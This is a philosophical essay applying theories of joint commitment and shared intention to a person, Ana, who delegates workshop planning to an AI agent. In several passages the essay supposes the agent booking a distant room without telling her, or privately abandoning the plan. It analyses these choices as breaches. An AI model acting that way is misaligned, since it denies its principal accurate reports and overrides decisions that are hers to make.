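Ana has things to report too. Suppose she wanted the workshop only because a grant required it, and the funder has privately told her that the grant no longer requires it. The original definition of a weak goal doesn't cover this case. Taken literally, it requires her to keep wanting the workshop until she and the agent mutually believe that the reason has gone. Tambe's restatement covers the case by committing a partner who privately learns that a goal has become irrelevant to saying so.

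### Does a log entry count?

Suppose the guild hall was on the approved list, and the agent records its cancellation in an activity log. Ana can open the log at any time, but she doesn't. She therefore doesn't believe that the hall has been cancelled, so she and the agent have no mutual belief about it. The agent still has its persistent goal of informing her, so it has to try something else, such as a direct message.

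It may not be enough for Ana to open the message. Clark and Brennan (1991) argue in *Grounding in communication* that people in conversation try to establish that what someone has said has been understood. Klein and colleagues use the psychologist Herbert Clark's "joint action ladder", on which a recipient has to notice a message, take in its contents, understand it and act on it. If someone has reached a higher rung, we can usually infer that they have reached the lower ones. If Ana moves her hotel booking to the new neighbourhood, she has probably read the message. But the agent can't safely assume that she has read it just because it was sent.

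Her silence may even mislead the agent. Klein and colleagues describe a common breakdown in which one party wrongly thinks the other knows something. The other doesn't know there is anything to ask about, so the first party takes the lack of questions as confirmation. In their example, Gary asks Veronica to give a colleague the presentation he used in Scotland. She sends the slides, unaware that he also meant the handouts for an exercise. The colleague confirms that he has received her file, and Gary thinks the matter is settled.

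Asking people to repeat back what they have understood can help, but according to the paper it probably would not have helped here, because Veronica had no reason to think the handouts worth mentioning. Gary would have done better to explain that he wanted his colleague to run the same session. Similarly, "your guests will now be 40 minutes from the workshop" is a better message to Ana than "venue updated", because she can see at once why the change matters to her.

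Mutual belief also requires more than Ana's understanding. If replies sometimes go missing, she can't be sure that her "got it" arrived. The agent can confirm that it did, but then it can't be sure that its confirmation arrived. In practice people stop after a round or two and assume the rest, but the definition requires beliefs about each other's beliefs at every level, without limit.

Levesque and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that partners can always reach the correct mutual belief. Without that assumption, the agent might learn that the workshop is impossible and also come to believe that it can never get word to Ana. It can't want what it believes impossible, so it stops wanting to inform her and no longer has even a weak goal. But the definition required the weak goal to last until the two mutually believed that the workshop was off, so they never had a joint commitment.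 This is Kautz's objection again, applied to the goal of reporting.

The paper suggests using the reason q as an escape clause. For example, Ana and the agent could agree that the plan lapses unless both have confirmed it by 1 June. If both know the date and remember the agreement, they can mutually believe that the plan has lapsed without exchanging messages. The drawback is that the plan lapses even if the workshop was going well. STEAM has a more modest safeguard, in which a team leader who gets no reply within a time limit resends the message. Tambe leaves the general problem of unreliable channels to future work.

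### When a message is worth sending

Cohen and Levesque's theory commits team members to reaching mutual belief but, as *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) points out, gives no precise policy for when to communicate. Jennings had his agents report that a joint goal was achieved as soon as they believed it. STEAM agents first compare the drawbacks of sending a message with those of staying silent.

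Suppose a pilot learns a fact that ends a joint activity. Let τ be the probability that the team doesn't already commonly know it, C_mt the cost of the poor coordination that would result if they didn't, and C_c the cost of a message. If B is the benefit of ending the activity cleanly, silence has an expected value of B − τC_mt, and a message has a value of B − C_c. A STEAM agent therefore communicates if and only if

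τ · C_mt > C_c

Suppose Ana's agent learns that the guild hall has cancelled. The hall may have told Ana as well, so the agent puts τ at 0.8. A late change of hotel would cost €300, and interrupting Ana costs the equivalent of €10. Since 0.8 × 300 = 240, which is far more than 10, the agent should tell her. (The figures are invented. STEAM itself used only low, medium and high values.)

Suppose the agent doesn't know that Ana has booked a hotel, and estimates that poor coordination would cost €10. Then 0.8 × 10 = 8, so it stays silent about the same cancellation. The rule depends on the agent knowing what Ana has already arranged, which it may know only if she has told it.

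The agent may also be unsure whether the activity is over. Tambe adds δ, the probability that it is, and C_n, the nuisance of a false alarm. The agent then announces the end if δτC_mt > C_c + (1 − δ)C_n. If a burst pipe gives the hall a 10 per cent chance of closing, and a false alarm would cost Ana €40, the left side is 0.1 × 0.8 × 300 = 24 and the right side is 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46, so the agent shouldn't announce that the hall is off.

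The agent could still warn her that the hall might close. STEAM has a separate message for threats, which carries no nuisance cost but brings less benefit than a definite announcement. Suppose she would still face €50 of trouble if the hall closed after a warning. Warning her would cost €10 + 0.1 × €50 = €15 on average, less than the €24 for silence.

Tambe argues that communicating selectively needn't violate the theory, because a joint intention commits partners to reaching mutual belief and doesn't require them to send messages. This argument works well when everyone can already see the fact, but less well when silence is safe only because little would go wrong. The partner may then never learn the fact, so there is no mutual belief and the commitment remains unfulfilled. In such cases STEAM relaxes the theory's standard, probably sensibly.

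His simulations show why a designer might accept that. A "cautious" team that always communicated sent at least 10 times as many messages as a "balanced" team that used the rule on the same mission. With more than six helicopters, the simulation of the cautious team couldn't keep up with real time. A "reckless" team, which communicated only when poor coordination would be very harmful, got stuck on its way to the battle even in normal conditions. It succeeded on a transport mission with one or two messages, but when Tambe made the transport helicopters arrive late, it performed badly while the balanced team still coped.

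These results come from software pilots, and a count of messages doesn't measure the demand on a person's attention. Klein and colleagues cite research on aviation accidents in which air traffic controllers' questions interrupted pilots during a checklist and led them to miss critical steps. A message that takes Ana a minute to read can therefore also disrupt her other work.

Judging each message separately can also miss harm that builds up over time. *Towards flexible teamwork in persistent teams* warns that communication choices that are best in the moment can damage the long-term goals of a team that stays together. For example, if Ana's agent saves her a minute each time by not reporting small changes, she may eventually feel she has to check everything.

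### The Basic Compact

Klein and colleagues derive a broader duty to report from human-factors research, which studies how people work with each other and with machines. In their view, joint activity depends on a "Basic Compact", a usually tacit agreement to do what coordination requires. Each party accepts some setbacks to its immediate goals, tries to be predictable, and watches for misunderstandings that could disrupt the work. A party that intends to drop out has to tell the others.

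A simplified version of Cohen and Levesque's convoy example illustrates the compact. Bob needs to follow Alice home from a party. If a third person arranges this and Bob isn't sure that Alice agreed, he may think she is lost when she detours through side streets. Once Alice has agreed directly with Bob, she also has to drive differently, and may have to give up a quicker but more complicated route.

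Under the compact, the agent should correct Ana about the distant room even if she approved only the goal, because she still thinks the venue is near her hotel and the agent knows that it isn't. Klein and colleagues accept that partners' shared understanding is never perfect and that maintaining it takes effort, but the compact gives no exact test for when a difference in what partners know is large enough to matter. It therefore leaves more to judgement than a joint persistent goal, which gives a precise condition for reporting but doesn't cover the distant room.

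The need for the broader duty is clearest in another of their aviation cases, a simulator study by Sarter and Woods. Pilots had entered altitude limits into the flight automation for an approach to one runway. When air traffic control changed the runway and the pilots entered the new one, the automation deleted the limits, though they still applied. The only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. Four of the 18 experienced pilots never noticed, and 12 of the 14 who did couldn't recover before the plane broke the limits. The plane could still land, so a duty to report only on the goal's status wouldn't have required the automation to warn the pilots.

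Agreeing at the start doesn't keep partners coordinated afterwards. *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues, 2019) discusses Rackham, a robot that guided visitors around a space museum from 2002 to 2005. Rackham's program dealt with commitments mainly when a tour was being arranged. The tours showed that the robot also had to keep checking that its visitor was there, and keep showing the visitor that it had detected them. The paper proposes a guide, not yet built at the time, that would stop and look back if a visitor fell behind, and would apologise and slow down if the visitor called "Wait for me!" Ana's approval likewise comes at the start, before either party has anything to report.

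The two accounts also differ on what to say about a partner who quits without telling the others. For Klein and colleagues, this partner has defected from a compact on which the others still rely. Under the definition given by Levesque and colleagues, this kind of defection can't happen, because reporting is part of having the commitment. If the agent learns that the workshop is impossible and forgets about Ana, it didn't keep its weak goal for as long as the definition requires, so the two never had a joint persistent goal. Ana will want to say that the agent was committed to her and let her down, which requires a kind of commitment that a partner can have and still break.

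## Gilbert's joint commitment and what the parties owe each other

Gilbert's theory allows for a partner who was committed and broke the commitment. For her, a joint commitment can survive a change of heart by one party, or even both, because it doesn't consist of what they still want. To apply the theory to Ana, we have to suppose that her agent can be a party to such a commitment.

### Committing two people as one

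Gilbert begins with how a person commits herself alone. Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, describes Sophia, who decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso and then absent-mindedly walks the other way. When she notices, she says that she meant to go there. Even if she chose the café on a whim, her decision commits her, and she is making a mistake if she goes elsewhere without changing her mind. Because she made the decision alone, she can cancel it without anyone else's agreement.

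No one can create a joint commitment alone. Suppose Bob says to Lily, "Shall we dance?" and she says, "Yes! Let's." Each has openly expressed readiness to commit the two of them together, and this is common knowledge between them. Gilbert thinks that, in the basic case, this is enough to create a joint commitment. Bob needn't be making a conditional commitment of his own to dance if Lily will. He is doing his part to create a single commitment, which doesn't exist until she does hers.

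People can come to share an intention without an explicit agreement. Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, imagines that Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together. They exchange pleased glances and start working out the details, and by then they share an intention to go. Gilbert understands an agreement as a joint commitment to endorse a plan.

A joint commitment constrains the parties as one. Other things equal, they together ought to do what they are jointly committed to, and neither party's inclinations are enough to outweigh this. Each party is then individually committed to act in a way that, combined with the other's actions, fulfils the joint commitment. Since they created the commitment together, they must also cancel it together, unless they have an understanding to the contrary.

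For Gilbert, a joint commitment is always a commitment to do something "as a body". Two people have a collective goal when they are jointly committed to endorse it as a body, which means that their separate actions and words must together emulate, as far as they can, a single person who endorses it. She doesn't mean that they acquire a group mind. If two people are giving a room one coat of paint and one has finished a wall, the other shouldn't paint it again, because a single painter wouldn't. Their actions therefore have to mesh, as Bratman's theory also requires, but Gilbert derives this requirement from the joint commitment rather than from each person's intention that their sub-plans mesh.

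### Four observations about a walk to the bank

In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert uses Marta and José's walk to the bank to illustrate four features of acting together that she thinks any theory should explain.

If José stops halfway, Marta can demand an explanation, tell him to keep walking and rebuke him. A bystander doesn't obviously have the standing to do any of this. Gilbert treats "Marta has the standing to demand that José keep walking" and "José owes it to Marta to keep walking" as two ways of describing the same relation, which she calls a directed obligation. Even with that standing, Marta may not be justified in making the demand, and she might do better to ask José whether something is wrong.

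Suppose José announces that he is going home. Marta may feel that he should have obtained her agreement, or concurrence, before deciding. According to Gilbert, people need each other's concurrence to change or abandon a shared intention.

Whether one party may stop without fault can depend on what they understand themselves to be doing. Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue, and they walk along together for as long as it suits them both. Patty can say "I'm stopping here" without fault, because the freedom to stop is part of their understanding. Incapacity is also a special case, since a person who can't go on usually just says so, and others accept that as enough.

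The collective goal can also differ from anyone's personal goal, as when Marta and José each secretly plan to give up halfway. Gilbert calls this disjunction. The last observation, motivational sufficiency, is that a collective goal is enough to make sense of what a participant does. "We are storming the Bastille" explains why someone is rushing forward, whatever their personal goal.

Joint commitment explains three of these observations fairly directly. José can't leave without Marta's concurrence because he can't cancel the commitment alone. Their personal goals can differ from the collective one because the commitment isn't made of personal goals. José has reason to keep walking even if he would rather be at home, because the commitment still binds him. Gilbert needs a further argument to show that José owes it to Marta to keep walking.

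### From co-authorship to standing

An armed robber can order you to hand over your money, but he has no standing to demand it. Gilbert explains the difference using the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that someone who demands an action with standing demands it as their own. So she has to explain how Marta could own José's future walking.

Gilbert answers that Marta and José together determined how each of them ought to act, and so put what she calls their "dibs" on each other's future actions. In this sense, José's walking now belongs to both of them, so Marta can demand it as a co-owner, and he can demand hers for the same reason.

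The weakest step in the argument is the one from authorship to ownership. I don't own your mornings just because I wrote your timetable. Gilbert can reply that José helped to write this one, so the constraint on him comes from his own will as well as Marta's. The philosopher Thomas H. Smith (2007), in a review of Gilbert's *A Theory of Political Obligation*, contrasts her view with traditional social contract theories, on which each person gives the others a claim on what he will do. On Gilbert's view, the creditors, who include the debtor, jointly take the claim. Smith doesn't mean this as an objection, but it shows that Gilbert can't rely on the familiar idea of giving someone your word, so her argument has to rest on co-authorship alone.

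These obligations also don't depend on whether the parties are doing anything good, which is one reason Gilbert denies that they are moral ones. Suppose Ulrich and Vance share an intention to do something evil. Each owes the other his part, in her sense, although neither ought to do it, all things considered. She says much the same about coercion. If I threaten to blow up your house unless you agree to play tennis tomorrow, and you agree, you owe me the game. You may still be right not to turn up, and I may be wrong to rebuke you for it. Bratman doubts that there is any entitlement in such cases, but Gilbert suggests that he has a different kind of entitlement in mind.

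Gilbert also doesn't think that a moral requirement is enough to give someone the standing to make demands. People who make an agreement usually come to rely on each other, and a moral principle such as Thomas Scanlon's principle of fidelity may then require them to act as expected. Gilbert replies that such a principle can establish what José must do, but not that Marta has the standing to demand it. The reliance is also a likely effect of the agreement, not part of it, so it can't explain obligations that come with the agreement itself.

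Gilbert also has an answer to Bratman's duet singers. She says they share an intention and, by declaring "no obligations", make a side agreement to proceed as if they owed each other nothing. This reading is possible, but it weakens the example as evidence for either side. If the theory fits both singers who rebuke each other and singers who have agreed not to, we can't use the absence of rebukes to test it.

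### What Ana approved

The agent's plan gives tasks to both Ana and the agent, and Ana approves it. This looks much like Bob and Lily's exchange, since one party proposes a course of action for both and the other accepts it.

But people also approve things merely to let them happen, as when a council officer approves a street party without joining it. If the plan had listed only the agent's bookings, and Ana had clicked a button to let the agent proceed, she might only have been giving permission. Because the plan also gives Ana tasks, her approval suggests that she has expressed readiness to be bound as well. She probably hasn't if she approved the plan without reading it, because Gilbert requires each party to be ready for the particular commitment and to express that readiness. Ana could still become committed later through her actions, as Jake and Kirsten did, for example by telling the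 agent which hotel she has chosen so that they can plan around it.

Suppose Ana is committed. She can demand that the agent find a venue and catering within the budget, and the agent can demand that she invite the speakers for the agreed dates. Neither can insist on a particular way of settling what the plan leaves open. Ana can't rebuke the agent for choosing fish over chicken, unless its choice interferes with something else they have agreed on.

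When the venue cancels, the agent can no longer use it, and asking Ana's permission to stop trying would make little sense. The agent only needs to tell her, just as a walker whose knee really has given out only needs to tell their companion. If the agent found another room near her hotel, for the same dates and a similar price, it would still be carrying out the plan, which never named a venue.

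The distant room is different because the plan says that the hotel and the venue will be within walking distance, so Ana can reasonably claim that the agent needed her concurrence. Even if the plan is unchanged because she can still move the hotel, the agent alone has chosen a repair that requires her to redo her part. By booking the room and saying nothing, it breaches the commitment, even though the dates and the budget are intact.

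Perhaps the agent had ten minutes to book the room and couldn't reach Ana. Booking it might then be justified, all things considered, but Ana would still have the standing to ask for an explanation. The rush wouldn't excuse the agent for staying silent over the following days.

We can derive a duty to report from Gilbert's requirement to act as a body, though her definition doesn't mention reporting. A single planner who had just booked a room 40 minutes from the hotel would know that when looking over the hotel booking. Two planners can emulate this only if the one who knows tells the other. The duty would apply even if the approved plan had said nothing about walking distance. Choosing the distant room would then only fill a gap in the plan, so the agent wouldn't need Ana's concurrence, but Ana would still be making arrangements around the old venue. Cohen and Levesque's definition doesn't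 require a report in that case, because the workshop can still take place.

Ana owes the agent the same. If she moves the hotel across town, she should say so before the agent pays for a room near the old one. If Ana wants to change the dates when a speaker can come only on 12 June, she needs the agent's concurrence. If she gives up on the workshop while the agent goes on paying deposits, it has the standing to rebuke her. That sounds odd, perhaps because people usually delegate on the understanding that they can call the task off. (Whether that makes the commitment one-sided is a question about authority, which Gilbert treats separately.) Even so, Patty tells Fred that she is stopping. A similar freedom would let Ana stop without asking the agent, but failing to tell it could still do harm.

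They also owe each other fair consideration of proposed repairs. In Gilbert's example, Will and Xenia share an intention. If Will proposes a reasonable sub-plan, Xenia is already under some pressure to accept it, because she is committed not to reject it capriciously. So if the agent proposes taking the distant room and moving the guests to a hotel nearby, Ana can't dismiss the idea on a whim, and the agent can't dismiss a reasonable counterproposal from her. Like Bratman's account, Gilbert's doesn't determine who has to give way.

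### When one party changes its mind

In *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, Smith (2015) says that Bratman and Gilbert place nearly the same demands on partners. Both expect partners to work together toward the goal, persist through difficulty, be flexible about their own roles and help each other. Smith thinks the main difference is how a party can escape these demands. On Bratman's theory, either party can end a shared intention by giving up their own intention, whereas Gilbert's requires the parties to fulfil the commitment or agree to drop it.

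Suppose Ana's agent decides, without telling Ana, that an online seminar would be better and stops intending the workshop. On Bratman's account they no longer share the intention, but on Gilbert's they are still jointly committed, and Ana can still demand a room in Lisbon from the agent.

Bratman objects that Gilbert introduces something fundamentally new where ordinary intentions would do. Smith defends her by pointing out that people can create a joint commitment just by making an agreement, which is nothing new. He compares joint commitment to promising, since someone who has promised stays bound by that past act until it is undone, whatever they now intend. Gilbert, however, would say that she and Bratman disagree about more than how commitments end. In her 2009 paper she argues that parties to a joint commitment also have more reason to conform while it lasts, because they owe each other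 that conformity.

Gilbert illustrates a silent change of mind with a hike. Ned and Olive plan to walk to the top of a hill. Early on, Ned realises it will be too much for him and decides to go only halfway, but he says nothing yet. Pam meets them and asks how far they are going, and Olive says their intention is to hike to the top. Gilbert thinks this is true, and would be true even if Olive had secretly made the same decision. Bratman thinks the shared intention ended when Ned changed his mind.

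### Testing the intuitions

Michael and Butterfill (2022), in *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, put this case to non-philosophers in three pre-registered online experiments. In the first, 92 people each read one of three versions. In the baseline version, neither hiker changed their mind. In the test version, both had secretly decided to turn back. In the "parallel" version, Ned and Olive had never planned to hike together. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether Olive's statement was accurate, whether she and Ned had a commitment to walk to the top, and whether they had an obligation to do so.

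The second experiment, with 91 people, replaced "Our intention is to hike to the top" with the more ordinary "We will walk to the top". The third, with 63 people, had no parallel version and used a five-set tennis match, which neither player could finish alone. On Gilbert's view, the secret decisions should make no difference to the ratings.

| Experiment | Accuracy: baseline | Accuracy: both secretly decide to stop | Commitment: baseline | Commitment: both secretly decide to stop |
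|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hike, "our intention" | 4.56 | 2.43 | 4.08 | 2.43 |
| Hike, "we will" | 4.50 | 2.44 | 4.19 | 2.93 |
| Tennis match | 3.88 | 3.47 | 3.70 | 2.83 |

Every difference between baseline and test was statistically significant except the one for the accuracy of the tennis player's statement. In the second experiment, people who read about the secret decisions gave much the same answers as people who read about hikers with no joint plan. Ratings of obligation didn't differ significantly between versions in any experiment.

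These results are a problem for Gilbert because she claims that people who share an intention understand what they owe each other. They don't settle the matter, though. The obligation question asked only whether Ned and Olive had an obligation to walk to the top, not whether either owed it to the other, as Gilbert claims. Some readers may also have rated Olive lower for misleading Pam, since she had already decided to turn back. As Michael and Butterfill note, both parties had changed their minds, so we don't know what people would say if only one had.

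Other experiments give Gilbert more support. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2019), in *Normativity in joint action*, told 153 Americans about Alexander, who comes across Will's broken-down car. He either walks past, helps to push for a few seconds, or offers his help and pushes for many minutes. Participants rated from 0 to 6 whether he should notify Will when he leaves. The median was 0 if he had walked past, 4 if he had helped briefly and 3.5 if he had helped longer. Participants saw little general obligation to help, so joining in seems to have created the duty to notify Will.

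The right to rebuke was less clear. When the researchers asked another 152 people how acceptable it would be for Will to call out "Hey, where are you going?", Alexander's help made no significant overall difference. They suspected that people were reluctant to criticise a helper, so they tried a case in which two people are walking down Fifth Avenue and one suddenly leaves. Participants saw more of a right to call out if the pair had spotted each other and chatted, but the median rating was only 1 out of 6, compared with 0 for strangers. The effect on the duty to notify was again larger.

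Gilbert also thinks that the person leaving needs the other's concurrence. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2021), in *Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action*, tested this with 214 American adults, using the same walk and a second version in which the pair exchange promises. They asked participants to what extent the two were acting together and whether the one who leaves "has to" seek permission.

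| The two walkers | Acting together (median, 0–6) | Has to seek permission (median, 0–6) |
|---|---|---|
| Happen to walk side by side | 1 | 0 |
| Spot each other and chat | 2.5 | 0 |
| Show stronger signs of walking together | 4 | 1 |
| Exchange promises | 4 | 3 |

The paper concludes that the duty to ask permission comes from promising, not from acting together. The data tend to support this, but the difference in permission ratings between the last two groups fell just short of statistical significance.

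Löhr (2022), in *Recent Experimental Philosophy on Joint Action*, objected to the wording of the questions. The earlier experiments asked whether people "should" notify a partner, while this one asked whether they "have to" ask permission. Someone can think people should vote in a local election without thinking they have to, so the second question may have drawn lower ratings for that reason alone. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2023), in *Response to Löhr*, defended their conclusion and reported new experiments designed to address his criticisms.

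The choice of a casual walk may also matter, because it closely resembles Patty and Fred's, in which Gilbert thinks either can stop at will. A fairer test would give the walkers a definite destination, like Marta and José's bank. Without one, Gilbert can attribute any low rating to a background understanding that either may stop, and the experiment can't count against her view.

The duty to notify is also awkward for Bratman. If one person can end a shared intention by changing their mind, it is unclear why they should still owe the other an explanation. Rachar (2021), in *Quasi-Psychologism about Collective Intention*, presses this problem against theories that build collective intentions out of individual ones. Bratman could appeal to ordinary moral duties, such as not leaving someone to rely on a plan you have dropped, but then the duty doesn't come from the shared intention.

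These studies tested how people judge someone who leaves, but Ana's agent is still working on the workshop and has changed the plan. If people judge such changes in the same way, most would expect the agent to tell Ana about the distant room, but fewer would expect it to ask her first. To be sure of being asked, she would do better, when she approves the plan, to have the agent agree to ask before changing it.

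## Joint plans in which one party can change or stop the plan alone

Ana may get her agent to agree to ask before it changes the plan, but she is unlikely to promise the same. People who delegate a task usually expect to be free to change or cancel it whenever they like. If Ana writes "forget the workshop", the agent should stop paying deposits, but it has no power to make her stop inviting speakers.

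One party's power to change or stop the plan alone is awkward for all three theories. Bratman leaves authority out of his, and Gilbert holds that by default nobody can cancel a joint commitment alone. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, a change of mind by Ana doesn't end a joint persistent goal.

Their definition is the easiest to adapt, because it makes the goal depend on a reason, q, which can be any proposition. Let q be "Ana still wants the workshop". Once she and the agent mutually believe that she doesn't, neither is bound. The agent has no similar exit, because q doesn't mention what the agent wants. Ana still can't end the commitment silently, at least on Tambe's version, which requires a partner to report that a goal has lost its point. But her side of the commitment now requires little more than that report, since she only has to keep the goal for as long as she wants the workshop.

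### Whose intention outlasts whose

Bratman's 2008 paper sets aside the cases of an orchestra with a conductor, a school trip led by a teacher, and a conversation in which a language teacher guides a beginner. He doesn't claim that the people in these cases share no intention, so we have to check whether his conditions for shared intention hold when one party is in charge.

Persistence interdependence is the most doubtful. If one of two piano movers gives up, the other has to give up as well. If Ana gave up the workshop, her agent would too, as it is supposed to, but if the agent gave up, Ana would probably keep her intention and try another agent or ring the venues herself.

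Ana can call off the workshop, but she and the agent may still depend on each other. A theatre director can sack her lead actor, but an hour before the first night she may be unable to put on the play without him. Ana's dependence on the agent depends on whether she could replace it, and that changes as the work goes on. In April she can easily start again, but on the evening when the agent is holding the last free room in Lisbon and has until midnight to confirm it, she may depend on the agent as much as it depends on her.

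Bratman also cares why one party's intention ends when the other's does. In a passage from his 2014 book, quoted in Butterfill's *Joint Action*, each party knows whether the other still intends the activity and responds rationally to that knowledge. An agent that reads Ana's message and drops the workshop may be doing this. If she just cuts off its access, the bookings stop, but the agent hasn't responded to her change of mind.

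One-way persistence also raises again the question of how each party can intend an activity that is partly up to the other, because Bratman's answer relied on each intention helping to sustain the other. Ana may not need that answer if she controls what the agent does. Bratman remarks in his 2022 lecture that in "special asymmetric cases" one person can control how another acts, and can therefore intend that the other act that way. Ana could then intend that the agent book a room much as she intends to send the invitations.

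The agent may be able to predict what Ana will do, even though it can't control her in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman suggested in 1997 that people can intend something they can't settle alone if they can reasonably predict that the others will act appropriately. The encyclopedia compares this to intending to work on a tan this afternoon because the forecast is good. Similarly, an agent could intend the workshop because it predicts Ana will keep wanting it.

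Someone who merely predicts what a partner will do may not share an intention with them. In one of Butterfill's examples, two strangers on a plane happen to be standing where the two of them block the aisle. Each correctly predicts that the other won't move, and so each intends that the two of them block the aisle. But they aren't doing it together in the way that two sisters would be if they had tacitly agreed to hold up the rowdy passengers behind them.

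Ana's control over the plan doesn't rule out a shared intention. A conductor can decide when the oboe comes in and still intend for that to happen through the oboist's own intention to play. Ana can likewise intend for the room to be booked through the agent's own intention. But if the agent has no intention of its own about the workshop, Ana's is an ordinary individual intention, and the agent is her means of carrying it out.

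### The captain and the painters

Scott Shapiro, a legal philosopher at Yale, thinks Bratman's theory can accommodate authority with small changes. In *Massively Shared Agency* (2011), he imagines a group of friends sailing from New York to Nova Scotia. On an earlier trip, they coordinated badly in storms and lost time deciding whether to stop in Maine because nobody had a strong preference. This time they make one of the group captain.

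Shapiro argues that the captain intends her sub-plans to mesh with the crew's, even though the crew have to fit in with her, because she needs mesh as much as they do. If she wants to rig the sail herself, she has to find out whether someone else is about to do it. If she plans to dock in Maine while the crew prepare for Nova Scotia, the boat is in trouble. When their plans conflict, she can bargain or adjust her own, as the crew can, but she can also give an order.

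When the captain orders a sailor to do something, she intends him to adopt it as a sub-plan and to revise his other sub-plans to fit. On Shapiro's definition, she has authority over him in this activity if she has these intentions about her orders, he intends to respond as she intends, and all this is common knowledge. If he then ignores an order, he acts irrationally, because he acts against his own intention to defer. He may still have had no good reason to form that intention, since the leader of a gang of bank robbers can have this kind of authority over its members.

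Shapiro calls authority a "mesh-creating" mechanism. It settles who has to give way after the venue cancels, which Bratman's and Gilbert's theories leave open. Ana can write "take the distant room and I'll move the hotel", and the sub-plans mesh again without bargaining, but she can do this only if she knows they have stopped meshing. Her authority therefore gives the agent another reason to report the conflict. An agent that quietly books the distant room makes a choice between Ana's hotel and her dates that she should have made.

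Authority also lets Shapiro include people who don't care about the goal. Abel offers Baker $1,000 to do as he is told, and offers Charlie the same. Abel tells Baker to scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie to put on the new coat. Halfway through, Charlie announces that he is quitting. Baker says it makes no difference to him, because he will get his money anyway. Baker intends to scrape, but he evidently doesn't intend that the two of them paint the house. If Charlie changes his mind and finishes, Shapiro thinks they will still have intentionally painted the house together. (If Abel paid only for a finished house, both men would have a reason to intend the whole job.)

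Shapiro concludes that people can act together by following a shared plan, even if they have no shared intention. Roughly, a plan is shared when someone designed it at least partly for the group's members to follow in carrying out the activity, and the members accept it. Accepting the plan means being committed to doing your own part and to letting the others do theirs. The members must also resolve conflicts peacefully and openly, and all of this must be common knowledge.

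This is much easier for Ana's agent to satisfy, since it could share the plan without caring whether anyone ever holds a workshop. But Baker is a poor model for the agent she wants. When Charlie quits, Baker doesn't pick up the brush, persuade Charlie to continue or even tell Abel, and Shapiro infers from this that Baker isn't committed to the painting. An agent with the same attitude would book its room and be under no rational pressure to mention the hotel.

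Shapiro says that people who design a joint activity as they go must intend the whole activity, because otherwise nothing would lead them to finish planning it. Abel did the planning for Baker, but Ana's agent drafted the workshop plan and is still filling it in, so the more discretion she gives it, the less it resembles Baker. Shapiro also expects that uncommitted participants will usually need detailed instructions and perhaps monitoring. Ana could manage an uncommitted agent by writing "tell me whenever a booking moves" into the plan, but she would have to think of each rule in advance.

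Shapiro also offers an account of authority for institutions in which nobody can check what everyone intends. A boss has authority even over an employee who has no intention of obeying, because most people in the firm accept a plan that gives the boss that position. A bank manager's "Approved" stamp takes effect whatever the manager was thinking. This might explain how Ana's click could authorise the agent even if she never read the plan. But it requires a wider group in which most people accept the rules. Ana and her agent are only two, so the rules would have to come from somewhere else, such as her employer or the company that provides the agent.

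### Bound until told to stop

In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert allows that one party's decisions can create joint commitments if the parties have first openly expressed their readiness to be jointly committed in this way, within certain limits. Ana and the agent could agree at the start that Ana decides the dates. If she later picks 12 and 13 June, both are committed to those dates without the agent having to agree again. An agent that could be a party to the commitment would then have the standing to demand that she correct invitations that give other dates, even though the decision was hers alone. On Shapiro's definition, by contrast, the captain's order puts rational pressure only on the sailor who intends to defer.

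The limits matter too. Authority over the dates of a workshop isn't authority to turn the workshop into a trade fair.

Gilbert also describes how two parties could have an understanding that one of them may leave freely. The other makes it clear at the outset that she is ready to cancel the commitment as soon as the first expresses the same readiness. In delegation, the agent would say this. When Ana later writes "stop", the agent has already agreed, so the two of them cancel the commitment together, as Gilbert's default rule requires.

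The agent is fully bound to the plan until Ana calls it off. She has not offered in return to let the agent end the plan alone, so it can't drop the workshop because it has come to prefer an online seminar. But if she cancels, the agent has no grounds to complain or to carry on in the name of their joint commitment. An agent can therefore owe its principal its part in a plan but owe her nothing further once she tells it to stop.

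This works only if she tells the agent. The agent agreed in advance to cancel when Ana *expressed* readiness, so a private decision to give up on the workshop leaves them both committed. Gilbert's account and the adapted version of Cohen and Levesque's definition both imply this, though for different reasons.

Being free to leave a joint plan also doesn't make someone free to extend it. Patty may leave Fred whenever she likes on their walk up Fifth Avenue, but Gilbert suggests that she might need his concurrence to stay with him as far as he is going. When she announces that she will come all the way to Central Park, Fred's "O-kay" may be a little uneasy. So an understanding that Ana may end the task doesn't by itself entitle her to add a third day to the workshop. She needs the agent's agreement for that, or the power to decide for both of them.

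Some philosophers would weaken the default rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many find Gilbert's ban on one party withdrawing alone too strong, and suggests that her idea might be more widely accepted as a kind of commitment that allows such withdrawal. It also describes a proposal, drawn from Abraham Roth's work, that each participant might have the authority to revise a shared intention alone when circumstances change. The others would have to go along unless they thought the revision was a mistake. Under that rule, the agent could move the workshop to the distant room, and it would be up to Ana to object. Because the rule applies equally to both, it gives the agent more power than most principals would want and Ana less than she would want. She usually expects to be able to change the plan because she has had a better idea, even if circumstances haven't changed.

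### Creatures with an owner

Gilbert also imagines an owner who directs a joint commitment from outside it. In a 2022 reply to Bratman, she describes Dee, who wants to buy human-like creatures to carry a heavy table up the steps to her house, play string quartets, and play together nicely when she has no work for them. Two firms bid for the job. The Bratman firm offers creatures that each keep their intention only as long as the others keep theirs. Dee worries that one of them will change its mind and walk off. The firm suggests adding a moral sense but can't guarantee the results, since one of the creatures might follow Ayn Rand.

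The Gilbert firm's creatures can make joint commitments, so none of them is free to abandon a commitment alone. Dee will decide which commitments they make by telling them what she wants done. She fears that they will be miserable, dreading each other's rebukes, but she signs up after the firm assures her that they needn't issue any. If one creature falls behind, the others will help it along if that is the most efficient course, and they will owe it to each other to do so.

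The story is mainly a joke about which theory makes for more reliable partners, but it also distinguishes two positions that Ana might occupy. Dee sets the creatures' goal but isn't a party to their commitment. The creatures at either end of the table owe their effort to each other, so if one lets go, the other has the standing to rebuke it. Their joint commitment doesn't give Dee that standing, though she may have some other complaint as the table's owner.

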